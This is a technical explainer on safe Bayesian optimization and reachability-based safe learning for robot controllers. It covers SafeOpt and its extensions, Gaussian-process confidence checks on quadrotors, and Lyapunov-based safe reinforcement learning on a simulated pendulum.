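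The same pattern appeared in tests on two real datasets. One contained 351 measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, taken under 126 configurations of stimulating electrodes, some of which are painful. The other contained ratings of 1,682 movies by 943 people, and a movie counted as unsafe if the user rated it below the average. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score. Starting from that movie, SafeOpt kept its first four recommendations above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. In all three tests, the prior was either exactly right or fitted to data of the same kind, an advantage that an agent starting from a single safe setting on a new machine does not have.

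### The guarantee and its limits

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the search eventually recommends a setting whose score is within ε of the best reachable score. Their proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of f, a β large enough for that bound, and an L that is an upper bound on the function's rate of change. It also assumes that the noise is bounded with mean zero and that the starting set is safe.

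The safety part of the proof is short. With a large enough β, all the intervals contain f at all settings and all rounds jointly. Then f(x) ≥ l(x), and since f can fall by at most L per unit of distance,

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ l(x) − L·d(x, x') ≥ h

for every setting x' that the algorithm certifies.

The argument for finding the best setting is longer. As long as the safe set stays the same, repeated trials must narrow the widest interval among the candidates. Once it is narrower than ε, either the safe set grows or the search has already certified everything within reach. This takes a finite number of trials, at most the smallest t for which

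t / (β²γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²

Here N is the number of reachable settings, γ is the most information that t measurements could give about f, and C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σₙ²). The formula covers the worst case, so it allows for far more trials than would be practical. With the kernel and noise of the worked example, 100 reachable settings, an accuracy of 0.1 and β held at 2, it allows for more than 600,000 trials.

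The word "reachable" is an important restriction. Suppose that the agent could learn f to within ε at every setting in its safe set S. It could then certify

R(S) = S ∪ {x : f(x') − ε − L·d(x', x) ≥ h for some x' in S}

Applying this rule repeatedly from the starting set eventually adds no new settings. The result is the reachable safe set. SafeOpt guarantees the best setting within this set, which may be much worse than the best safe setting overall.

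For example, suppose a machine has one parameter. Its score is safe from 0 to 2, drops below the threshold between 2 and 3, and is safe again from 3 to 5, with the best setting at 4. A search that starts at 0 will never reach 4. If x'' is an unsafe setting, then f(x'') < h, so the safety margin f(x') − h at any safe setting x' must be smaller than L·d(x', x''). The zone certified as safe from x' therefore ends before the nearest unsafe setting. More trials do not help, because they can only bring the lower bound closer to the true value. With two or more parameters, the search can go around an unsafe patch, but it cannot cross an unsafe band that separates two safe regions.

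An engineer who knows a safe setting on the far side can add it to the starting set. *GoSafe* (2021) instead relies on the fact that a robot's trial unfolds over time. The algorithm learns the states from which a backup controller can rescue the robot. It can then test a setting outside the certified region and switch to the backup if the robot is close to failing. Under additional conditions, this restores the guarantee of finding the best safe setting overall.

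### Thirty flights

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran a modified SafeOpt on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor helicopter. They call this the first use of safe Bayesian optimization on a real robot. The drone's built-in controller was proprietary, so they had no accurate model for calculating good settings.

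In each 5-second trial, the drone had to move one meter sideways. SafeOpt tuned two gains, which determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and to its velocity. It searched a grid of 10,000 combinations, with each gain between −0.6 and 0.1, including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The search started with both gains at −0.4, a stable controller that performed poorly. The score penalized deviations in position, velocity, pitch and angular velocity, as well as control effort. A setting counted as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than the starting controller.

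The GP had a Matérn kernel whose functions are differentiable only once, so it allowed the score to vary fairly roughly with the gains. The lengthscale was 0.05 for both gains. The correlation between two settings was therefore 0.48 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.14 at a distance of 0.1, so each flight was informative only about nearby settings. The prior standard deviation was 5 percent of the starting controller's score, and the noise standard deviation was 10 percent. The confidence interval used β = 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues chose all these values by judgment before the first flight. They advise erring toward short lengthscales and large variances, although this requires more trials.

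None of the 30 flights fell below the threshold. The first few used gains close to the starting ones, the next ones ranged widely as the safe set grew, and the last ones clustered around the best setting. The final controller moved the drone quickly and smoothly to its target. The paper shows this improvement in plots of the flights but does not quantify it. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have followed its selection rule and begun with both gains at 0.1, where uncertainty was greatest and the drone is unstable.

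### A crash with a safe score

In those flights, the score measured both safety and performance, which works only if dangerous controllers also score badly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes what happened when they no longer did.

The experimenters had switched to a more sophisticated controller with two parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio, and to a simpler score, the average distance between the drone and its target position. Short time constants reduce the tracking error by making the drone react aggressively, but they also amplify measurement noise. With safety still defined by the score, SafeOpt moved toward time constants as low as 0.3, and the experimenters ended the run after the drone's first serious crash. The definition of safety caused the crash, not an error in the GP's uncertainty about the score.

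The extended algorithm, SafeOpt-MC (for multiple constraints), models each safety requirement as a function gᵢ(x) with its own measurements and confidence intervals. A setting is safe only if every gᵢ(x) is at least zero, so the algorithm requires the lower confidence bound of each one to be at least zero. It then runs the candidate with the widest interval for any of the functions, including performance. The guarantee still holds but allows for more trials, because the algorithm has more functions to learn.

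The drone experiment added a maximum angular velocity of 0.5 radians per second, since rapid rotation is a sign that the drone is oscillating around its target. With this limit, the search stopped before it reached the dangerous time constants and found an improvement by increasing the damping instead.

| Task | Parameters tuned | Safety requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m sideways | two gains | overall score | no violations in 30 flights |
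| 1 m sideways | time constant, damping ratio | tracking error | crash |
| 1 m sideways | time constant, damping ratio | tracking error, angular velocity | no violations |
| Circle at 1 m/s | time constant, damping ratio | tracking error up to 0.2 m, angular velocity | no violations |
| Circle at rising speed | time constant, damping ratio | same as for the circle at 1 m/s | safe up to 1.8 m/s |

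Certifying the angular velocity took some effort. The drone could hardly complete the maneuver below 0.4 radians per second, so the margin to the limit was rarely more than 0.1. The GP for this requirement had a prior standard deviation of 0.25 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. After a single flight with a measured margin of 0.1, the lower bound at that setting is −0.10. Raising the bound above zero takes five such flights at the same setting, although flights at neighboring settings also help.

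In the last experiment, the drone flew a circle of radius 1 meter at increasing speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues added the speed to the GP as an extra input, called a context, that the algorithm takes as given when it chooses the parameters. The kernel treats similar speeds as related, so flights at 1 meter per second helped certify settings as safe at slightly higher speeds. Each time, the experimenters chose the highest speed for which the GP could certify at least one setting. They reached 1.8 meters per second, and the best time constant rose with the speed. Settings that were safe and best at low speed were unsafe at that speed because the drone could no longer keep up with the moving target.

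### Where the implementation departs from the proof

The algorithm on the drone differed from the one in the theorem, first because it did not use a Lipschitz constant. Too small a constant lets unsafe settings through, too large a constant makes the search overcautious, and the kernel already contains an assumption about smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore certified a setting directly when its lower confidence bound was at least zero. To identify expanders, the program updates the GP as if a trial had returned its upper bound, then checks whether any new setting would qualify. They proved that this version is still safe under the same assumptions about the norm and β, but could not easily prove that it explores the whole reachable set.

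They also dropped the overlap rule, so a lower-than-expected reading could reduce a lower bound and shrink the safe set. This is arguably better for a real machine, where an early interval may have been wrong.

Fixing β at 2 had more serious consequences for safety. The theoretical value depends on the norm limit and increases as data arrive. The authors considered it too conservative for experiments. They say a constant β roughly limits the probability of failure in each trial, not over the whole run. The safety proof no longer applies unless the constant is as large as the theoretical value. The drone's record of no violations is therefore evidence of how a cautious prior with short lengthscales performed on one machine. In the nonlinear experiments, the authors found that their prior had been conservative for the real system.

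They still took the precaution of keeping the hyperparameters fixed throughout each run, because the intervals may not contain the true function if the program re-estimates the hyperparameters as it goes.

### Learning about safety only where it matters

SafeOpt's caution can also waste trials. It keeps testing the edge of the safe set as long as the set might grow, even if the best setting is in the middle and already certified as safe. StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), first expands the safe set and then optimizes within it, but it still explores the entire edge.

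Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, use the task to choose which part of the edge to explore. Their algorithm, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on to an optimizer that ignores safety, such as GP-UCB. The optimizer proposes a setting, and the agent runs it if the lower bounds certify it as safe. If they don't, GoOSE tests certified settings that could help establish whether the proposal is safe. It continues until it either certifies the proposal or finds that even the upper bounds, with an allowance for the accuracy ε, could not justify it. In the latter case, GoOSE removes the proposal from the list and the optimizer proposes another.

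The safety condition is as strict as before, and in the worst case GoOSE may still have to explore everything. It saves time by skipping settings at the edge of the safe set that no proposal makes relevant. Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and 10 of two variables. GoOSE approached the best safe score faster than both. Its lead was larger with two variables, where the safe set has a longer edge and more of that edge is irrelevant to the optimum.

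They also simulated a Mars rover that had to find a safe path to a target, using real terrain maps from 16 locations. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the simulation set the limit at 25. GoOSE needed 30 percent as many measurements to find a first path as an earlier method that explores the whole safe region, and its exploration cost was 13 percent of that method's. A competing algorithm by Wachi and colleagues had an even lower exploration cost, at 0.7 percent. However, it needed more measurements than GoOSE and about 14 times as much computing time per step, and it is not guaranteed to find a path where one exists. The GP's hyperparameters came from 1,000 measurements at random locations on each map. On Mars, such measurements might come from satellite images.

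### Current use

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review by Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), covers 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune a controller on real hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used the basic method without extensions. The review classifies six of the 16 as work on laboratory demonstrators, such as quadrotors and pendulums, and five as work on industrial systems, including a free-electron laser and precision machinery for the semiconductor industry. The rest involved walking robots, a race car and other robots. Most of the 110 papers tuned fewer than ten parameters.

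Safe Bayesian optimization is still applied much as it was on the first quadrotor. Most applications set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3, and the most common prior is the same Matérn kernel with short lengthscales. Stenger and colleagues write that such constants often invalidate the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behavior. A variant that relies only on the Lipschitz constant has been used to tune steering controllers for cars.

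Many of these projects also fix the hyperparameters in advance, but according to the review, it is not always clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function. In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues tuned an autonomous race car with β = 2 and short lengthscales. They reported safety violations in trials on the car and traced them to misspecified hyperparameters.

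## A quadrotor that checks its Gaussian process against new data

SafeOpt never tests the confidence intervals its safety depends on. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe a system that compares its GP with new measurements during operation and switches to a backup controller when the two don't match. They tested it on quadrotors learning to fly up and down close to the ground.

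The system has two controllers. The learning controller, which can be any learning algorithm, normally sets the thrust. The safe controller overrides it when a collision could otherwise become unavoidable, or when the GP no longer fits the data. The system chooses between them at every moment of the flight, whereas SafeOpt approves a setting in advance for a whole trial.

### The missing part of the model

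The engineers start from a simple model of vertical flight. The state x consists of the altitude h and the vertical velocity v, and the velocity changes at the rate

dv/dt = k_T u + k₀ + g + d(x)

where u is the thrust command, between 0 and 1, and g is −9.8 m/s². Fisac and colleagues determined the constants k_T and k₀ by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The last term, d(x), is the disturbance. It stands for everything that the model leaves out, such as aerodynamic effects.

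The system measures the disturbance by taking the acceleration it observes and subtracting what the other terms predict. Each difference is a noisy reading of d at the current state. From these readings, a GP with a squared exponential kernel and separate lengthscales for altitude and velocity computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) at every state. The system then takes μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) as the range of possible disturbances. If the GP is right, this range contains d(x) with 95 percent probability at any one state.

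### A game against the disturbance

The safe states still have to be computed from the range of disturbances. A quadrotor one meter above the floor is safe if it is hovering, but may be unable to avoid a crash if it is falling fast. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a controller can still avoid a collision. It treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game that, at each moment, takes the most harmful value in its range.

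Let l(x) be the distance to the floor or the ceiling, whichever is nearer, with negative values beyond them. In the experiments the floor was at 0 and the ceiling at 2.8 meters. The value V(x) is the smallest l that a flight starting from x will ever reach if the controller and the disturbance both play their best. A computer calculates it on a grid of states. It starts with V = l and repeats the update

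V(x) ← min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + Δt·f(x, u, d)) }

until the values stop changing. Here f is the rate at which the state changes and Δt is a short time step. As the step shrinks, the update turns into a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which the software solves numerically.

The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. While V(x) is above zero, the learning controller may do anything. When V(x) reaches zero, the safe controller takes over and applies the thrust that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. The vehicle cannot leave the set without crossing its boundary, so intervening there is enough if the disturbance range is correct.

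A simplified calculation shows how the range affects the size of the safe set. Suppose full thrust can accelerate the vehicle upward at 5 m/s², net of gravity, and the disturbance can accelerate it downward by at most D everywhere. A vehicle descending at speed v then needs a distance of v²/(2(5 − D)) to stop. If we ignore the ceiling, V(x) is the altitude minus this stopping distance.

| Largest downward disturbance D | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Stopping distance from 3 m/s |
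|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.44 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.5 m/s² | 0.57 m | 1.29 m |
| 3.0 m/s² | 1.00 m | 2.25 m |

With D = 1.5, the safe controller would interrupt a 3 m/s descent at a height of 1.29 meters, while with D = 0.5 the learning controller could continue down to 1.00 meter. When the range comes from a GP, the worst downward push corresponds to the lower confidence bound μ(x) − 1.96σ(x). More data usually raise this bound by shrinking σ(x), so the safe set grows and the learning controller can fly lower and faster.

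A range that is too narrow makes the safe controller act too late. If D is 1.5 m/s² but the real downward disturbance is 2.5 m/s², a vehicle that starts braking from 2 m/s at the calculated height of 0.57 meters will hit the floor at about 1.1 m/s, even at full thrust.

### Where the range has to be correct

Earlier work on reachability usually assumed that the range contained the true disturbance everywhere. Fisac and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. For any α ≥ 0, the states where V(x) = α form a contour around the states with higher values. If the range contains the true disturbance at every state on that contour, the safe controller can keep the vehicle inside the contour indefinitely, even if the range is wrong elsewhere.

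In the simplified calculation, the contour V(x) = 0.3 contains the states from which the vehicle can just stop 0.3 meters above the floor. Suppose the range is correct above that height but wrong below it. A safe controller that waits until V(x) = 0 may let the vehicle descend into the region where the range is wrong, while one that intervenes at V(x) = 0.3 never does. So the system can benefit from intervening early, while a correct contour still lies between the vehicle and the floor. To do that, it needs a way to detect that the range may be wrong.

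### Testing the range during the flight

Calculating V takes seconds or longer, so the system stores the range and the resulting V and uses them for a while. Meanwhile it keeps adding new readings to the GP, with the hyperparameters fixed. The local safety confidence λ(x) is the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies in the stored range:

λ(x) = Φ( (d₊(x) − m(x)) / s(x) ) − Φ( (d₋(x) − m(x)) / s(x) )

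Here d₋ and d₊ are the ends of the stored range, m and s are the updated posterior mean and standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Just after the system calculates a new range, λ is 0.95 everywhere. The learning controller keeps control only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) is above a threshold λ₀, which the designer sets below 0.95.

With fixed hyperparameters, surprising readings do not increase a GP's posterior standard deviation, but they do move its mean. Comparing the new mean with a range stored before those readings therefore reveals the surprise. If s stays at its old value, λ depends on the shift of the mean as follows:

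| Shift of the mean, in standard deviations | λ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.15 |

In the earlier example with two measurements, this test would have flagged the reading of −3 at x = 0.6 that led the agent to extend its safe set far to the left. Before that reading, the interval at x = −1 ran from −0.69 to 2.49. Afterward the mean was 3.87, so the probability that the function lay in the old interval was only 0.02. At x = 0.6, the corresponding probability was practically zero. A shift in either direction counts as evidence against the model, including one that makes an action look safer.

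The test takes control away from the learning algorithm until the confidence recovers or the system has calculated a new range. It does not widen the existing range, unlike methods that adjust it after recorded violations. The hyperparameters change only when the system recalculates the range, using the values that maximize the marginal likelihood of the data.

In the flight tests, Fisac and colleagues simplified the formula by leaving s at its old value, which they call conservative. This is true while the updated mean lies inside the stored range, because a smaller s would give a higher λ. When the mean is outside the range, a smaller s would give a lower λ, so the simplification overstates the confidence. This makes no difference if λ₀ is at least 0.5, because λ is always below 0.5 when the mean is outside the range. The paper does not give the value of λ₀ used in the flights.

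This test gives a local guarantee that, with probability at least λ(x), the safe controller can keep V from falling at that moment. The proof requires the range to be correct along a whole contour, so a stronger test would calculate the probability of that. But the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 states at once, and even that was too slow for many robots.

### An earlier test with a range ten times too small

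The idea goes back to a 2014 paper by many of the same researchers. In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues used a simpler test based on the latest reading of the disturbance. They measured the reading's distance from the nearer end of the range, as a fraction of half the range's width. This margin is 1 in the middle, 0 at either end and negative outside. When it fell to 0.1 or below, the system shrank the safe set to the contour through the current state and kept it that size until the next GP update.

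This rule can cause many false alarms. The range was μ(x) ± 2σ(x), so the rule takes effect when the disturbance is at least 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even if the GP is right, this has a 7 percent chance of happening at any one state. The 2017 test combines many readings into a probability and can return control to the learning algorithm without waiting for a new model.

To test the check, Akametalu and colleagues gave a quadrotor an initial range ten times narrower than their earlier one. Without the check, the vehicle hit the ground twice in a 60-second flight. With it, the system immediately detected disturbances outside the range and kept shrinking the safe set until the vehicle was at the state with the highest V on the grid. There were no collisions. The vehicle could hardly move, but the system then had data for a new range and a safe set of normal size. Because the original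 range was wrong everywhere, no contour met the condition in the proof, so the retreat worked without being guaranteed to.

### Learning to fly from nothing

The 2017 paper reports three flight experiments, each with a different combination of the components.

| Experiment | Range used for the safe set | Online check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained controller | fixed at ±1.5 m/s² | off | no collisions |
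| Repeated GP updates | ±1.5 m/s², then from the GP | on | no collisions |
| Fan | fixed at ±2 m/s² | on | no collisions |
| Fan | fixed at ±2 m/s² | off | repeated collisions |

In the first, the learning controller had to make a quadrotor alternate between altitudes of 1.5 and 0.1 meters. The controller's adjustable weights all started at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. At the boundary of the safe set, the safe controller commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover just above the floor. Control then switched back and forth between the two controllers near the boundary for some time. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller made the quadrotor climb toward its target. By 60 seconds the quadrotor was roughly following the required path, and the safe controller intervened only during the fast descents.

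This flight tested the game-based controller with a range that the engineers had chosen by hand rather than one from the GP. It also showed that interventions can slow learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and gains little while another controller is flying. Akametalu and colleagues had addressed this problem in a simulated cart-pole task by adding a penalty that rises steeply as V approaches zero. The controller then took less time to learn to swing up the pendulum and needed fewer interventions.

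### A GP that became confident too early

The second experiment used every component. The quadrotor had the same task but started with hand-tuned weights. For the first 10 seconds the range was ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. The system then fitted a GP to the data from those 10 seconds and calculated a new range and safe set, which took about 2 seconds.

The new range was too narrow in parts of the state space, and the new safe set was too large. Soon after the change, the measured disturbances repeatedly came close to the range's limits. Each time the confidence fell too far, the safe controller took over and moved the vehicle to states with higher V. This kept the vehicle away from the ground, even though the stored safe set would have allowed it to go lower.

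The next GP used the first 20 seconds of data. Its safe set was larger than the initial one but smaller than the one from 10 seconds of data, and the check caused no further interventions. The vehicle later flew outside its initial safe set, but its whole path lay within the final one.

This is the paper's most direct evidence about the GP's uncertainty. After 10 seconds of flight, the GP's predicted range was too narrow to rely on, even though its hyperparameters had been fitted to the same data. The check compensated for this error in this flight, and more data then reduced the error.

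### The fan

The third experiment introduced a disturbance partway through the flight. A lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path while its learning controller improved. The safe set came from a fixed range of ±2 m/s², which was easily wide enough for normal flight. The GP served only to calculate the confidence λ.

About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan that stood on the ground. It pointed sideways at the quadrotor and slightly upward, so the airflow had more effect at low altitude. The quadrotor had to use some of its control capacity to stay level and in place against the wind, and this also disturbed its vertical motion.

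Without the check, the quadrotor followed its path down into the airflow and hit the ground several times, then did so again when the path next led into that region. With the check on, the system detected the mismatch near the floor, the safe controller took over, and the vehicle stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. Its path still called for low altitudes, so avoiding a crash meant leaving part of the task undone.

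The comparison isolates the effect of the check well, since both flights used the same safe set and the same fan, but the paper shows only one flight of each kind, so it does not establish how often the check would fail. The fan also violated an assumption of the GP, which treats the disturbance at a given state as constant over time. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the GP so that old readings count for less.

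### Warnings that come too late

This kind of check can react only after the vehicle has measured something unexpected. The fan was a favorable test because its airflow grew stronger toward the ground, which gave the system some warning before the vehicle was in danger. A disturbance that began abruptly just above the floor would have given less warning.

Fisac and colleagues derive a minimum warning time. If the true disturbance is currently inside the range by a margin r, it will stay inside for at least

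r / ((L_d + L_D) C)

L_d and L_D limit how fast the disturbance and the range can change with the state, and C limits how fast the state can change over time. For example, with a margin of 0.5 m/s², a combined L_d + L_D of 2 and C = 5, the time is 0.05 seconds. The true L_d depends on the unknown disturbance, so the designer has to assume a value.

When the warning comes, the safe controller still uses the V calculated from the disturbance range now in doubt. Full thrust is probably the right response to a fall toward the floor whatever the exact disturbance, so vertical flight is an easy test. In a system where the best escape depends on the disturbance, the safe controller could choose the wrong action.

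In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) consider the earlier practice of retreating to a smaller region during recalculation to be overly conservative.

### Coverage along the boundary

The range in these experiments has only pointwise coverage, but the proof requires it to be correct along a whole contour. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wider the range may have to be. The paper combines reachability with a GP that models the full dynamics without an engineers' model, and calculates the scaling factor β needed to cover the true function at every point on a grid of 15,129 combinations of state and control.

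The first example has two uncertain components. Covering both at a single point with 95 percent probability takes β = 2.45. Covering both across the whole grid took β = 4.73 for 90 percent probability and β = 5.32 for 99 percent. These wider ranges still gave useful safe sets, containing 75 and 71 percent of the truly safe states. Full coverage is sufficient for safety but not necessary. In one case, the true function went outside a range with β = 4.26, yet the safe set contained no unsafe states.

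The true dynamics in that example were drawn from the GP prior. Oh and colleagues also tested a misspecified prior, using a system with random polynomial dynamics. They fitted the hyperparameters to 50 noise-free observations, compared three kernels, and chose β for 90 percent coverage.

| Kernel | β used | Largest actual error, in standard deviations | Truly safe states recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
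| Squared exponential | 4.11 | 3.28 | 92.4% |
| Squared exponential plus linear | 4.18 | 3.32 | 91.9% |
| Matérn | 4.44 | 4.30 | 57.0% |

The wide ranges held at all 10,000 combinations tested, although only narrowly for the Matérn kernel. A factor of 2.45 would have failed for at least one combination with every kernel. This result is encouraging for uniform ranges under moderate misspecification, but it comes from a single system with noise-free data, and the guarantee still assumes that the prior is right.

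### The cost of more dimensions

The quadrotor experiments used two state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Safety for Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Akametalu (2018) considers grid methods generally impractical above about six variables. The GP adds computation that grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

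Herbert and colleagues give computing times for a quadrotor model with ten state variables. A grid with 50 points per variable has about 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a thousandth of a second per point, one calculation would take about 3 million years. They split the model into two parts with four variables each and one with two, which reduced the time for an update to 3.1 hours. They cut this to about 2 minutes by starting from the previous solution and refining a coarse grid. The split is exact only if the parts do not influence each other or do so in restricted ways, as when a quadrotor stays close to a level hover.

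Faster hardware has since removed much of the delay for small systems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved a problem with four state variables and about a million grid points in 16 milliseconds on one workstation graphics processor. At that speed a robot could update its safe set many times a second, but faster updates would not have corrected the GP whose uncertainty estimates were too low after 10 seconds of data.

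For larger systems, researchers approximate V with a neural network instead of calculating it on a grid. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate results on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. But as Weekly and Bayen note, a learned V is harder to certify than one calculated on a grid. An error in the network could misplace the boundary of the safe set even if the GP's range were correct, and a check that only compares disturbances with that range would not detect the error.

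## Learning a system's dynamics from inside a safe region

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) find safe states using a condition that covers only the next step, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability solves a game over whole trajectories. Their algorithm balances a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod with its pivot at the bottom, while learning how the pendulum moves. It collects data only in states from which the current controller can bring the pendulum back upright, and enlarges this set as the GP's uncertainty shrinks.

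The motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum falls whatever the controller does. A controller's region of attraction is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside and from which it eventually reaches its target. The pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity, and leaving the region counts as a failure.

### An energy that has to fall

A marble rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction until it comes to rest at the bottom. A Lyapunov function v(x) generalizes this energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Consider the set of states where v(x) is at most c. If v falls at every step from every state in this set except the target, the system never leaves the set and eventually reaches the target. The algorithm can therefore certify a controller by checking only single steps.

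For the pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues set v to an estimate of the total future penalty under the controller. Every moment away from upright adds to the penalty, so the remaining total falls as the pendulum returns.

The engineers supply a rough model of the motion, and a GP learns the model's error. Together they predict the next state μ(x, u) after action u, with posterior standard deviation σ(x, u). If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v falls for every next state in the confidence interval when

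v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u) < v(x)

For example, suppose a machine has a single state variable x and a target of 0. Without control, its deviation grows by 20 percent per step, and the controller can push it back by at most 0.3 per step. The next state is 1.2x − u, where u is the controller's push, and v(x) is the distance from zero. At full push, a state x above 0.25 moves to 1.2x − 0.3, which is smaller than x only if x is below 1.5. The true region of attraction therefore runs from −1.5 to 1.5. If the GP has the same uncertainty βσ everywhere, the decrease condition becomes x < 1.5 − 5βσ.

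| Uncertainty βσ | Certified region |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.10 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| 0.04 | −1.3 to 1.3 |
| 0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

No state very close to the target can pass this test. With βσ = 0.1, a state at 0.05 might move to 0.1. The algorithm therefore needs an initial controller known to be safe in a small region around the target, and it counts that region as having passed.

A computer can check only finitely many states, so the algorithm tests a grid and requires v to fall by an extra margin that covers the states in between. The margin is the distance to the nearest grid point multiplied by L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v, where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. In the example, both constants are 1.2 and L_v is 1. With grid points 0.02 apart, the margin is 0.036, and the certified region for βσ = 0.1 shrinks from ±1.0 to ±0.82. A finer grid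 would restore most of the lost region but take longer to check.

### One round of learning

In each round, the algorithm first adjusts the controller to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty that grows with the upper confidence bound on v at the next state. It then finds the largest c for which every grid state with v(x) ≤ c passes the test. If the new region is smaller than the old one, the algorithm can go back to the previous controller.

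Next, the algorithm chooses a state and an action to try. It considers only pairs for which the state and every next state in the confidence interval lie in the certified region, and picks the pair with the widest interval for v. It then drives the system to that state, takes the action, measures the result and updates the GP.

An exploratory action may raise v for one step, as long as the system stays in the region where the controller can recover. Suppose the one-variable machine has a certified region of ±1.0 and βσ = 0.1. At x = 0.5 it may try any push, because even the full 0.3 away from the target leaves the next state at most 1.0. At x = 0.9 it must push back by at least 0.18 to stay in the region.

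Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true one and exploration never takes the system out of it. The proof assumes a differentiable kernel and a known limit B on the RKHS norm of the model error. It uses

β = B + 4σₙ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where γ is the same measure of information as in SafeOpt's bound. The algorithm also eventually certifies everything that an ideal learner could certify if it knew v at the next state to within ε. As with SafeOpt, the number of measurements in the worst case is impractical, because it grows with the number of reachable grid points. A grid of 100 angles, 100 velocities and 20 torques already has 200,000 combinations. The exploration proof also assumes that the controller can drive the system to any state in the region, which a real machine may not allow.

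### The pendulum after 50 measurements

An earlier experiment with a fixed controller shows that, without the GP, the calculated safe region can be too large. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, simulated a pendulum that could not recover from angles above 30 degrees. The engineers' model was linear, ignored friction, and used a mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg. In that model, a torque that can just hold the real pendulum at 30 degrees would hold it at 43 degrees. The region of attraction calculated from the model alone was larger than the true one, so it included states from which the pendulum would fall.

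The GP method started from a region of ±5 degrees and ±10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its certified region was much closer to the true one but still inside it. Part of the remaining gap came from the margin for the grid.

The 2017 experiment also trained the controller, a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The engineers' model again used too low a mass and no friction, so the initial controller pushed too weakly and had a small region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region had grown and was still inside the true one. The new controller brought the pendulum back upright much more effectively. The paper shows both improvements in plots but gives no numbers.

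The program fixed β at 2, as on the quadrotor. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state separately rather than at all states at once. The exploration guarantee no longer applied either, because the program used the GP's intervals directly to extend the region and tested only actions close to those of the current controller. The result is therefore evidence from one simulated system with a mildly wrong model, and the theorem does not cover it.

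### Keeping a way back

The Lyapunov method lets the system take one exploratory action before the controller must be able to recover. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) presents SafeMPC, which lets the system leave its known safe region for several steps. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. SafeMPC accepts a plan only if it keeps the system within its limits and ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe. Berkenkamp points out in his thesis that a region certified by the Lyapunov method could serve as this final region, with its controller as the backup.

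The return path has to work for all the dynamics that the GP considers possible. After one step the next state lies in a confidence interval, so the second prediction has to start from a whole set of states. SafeMPC encloses each set in an ellipsoid. With one state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval, and its half-width w grows from one step to the next according to

w_next = |a|w + βσ + L_g w + ½L_h w²

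Here a is the slope of the engineers' model, L_g bounds how fast the unknown error can change with the state, and L_h bounds how fast the slope of the engineers' model can change. The first term carries the existing uncertainty forward, the second adds the GP's uncertainty at the center of the interval, and the last two account for how other points in the interval may behave differently from the center.

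If the system finds no acceptable plan at a new step, it follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The old plan's return path is still valid, so the system always has a safe action.

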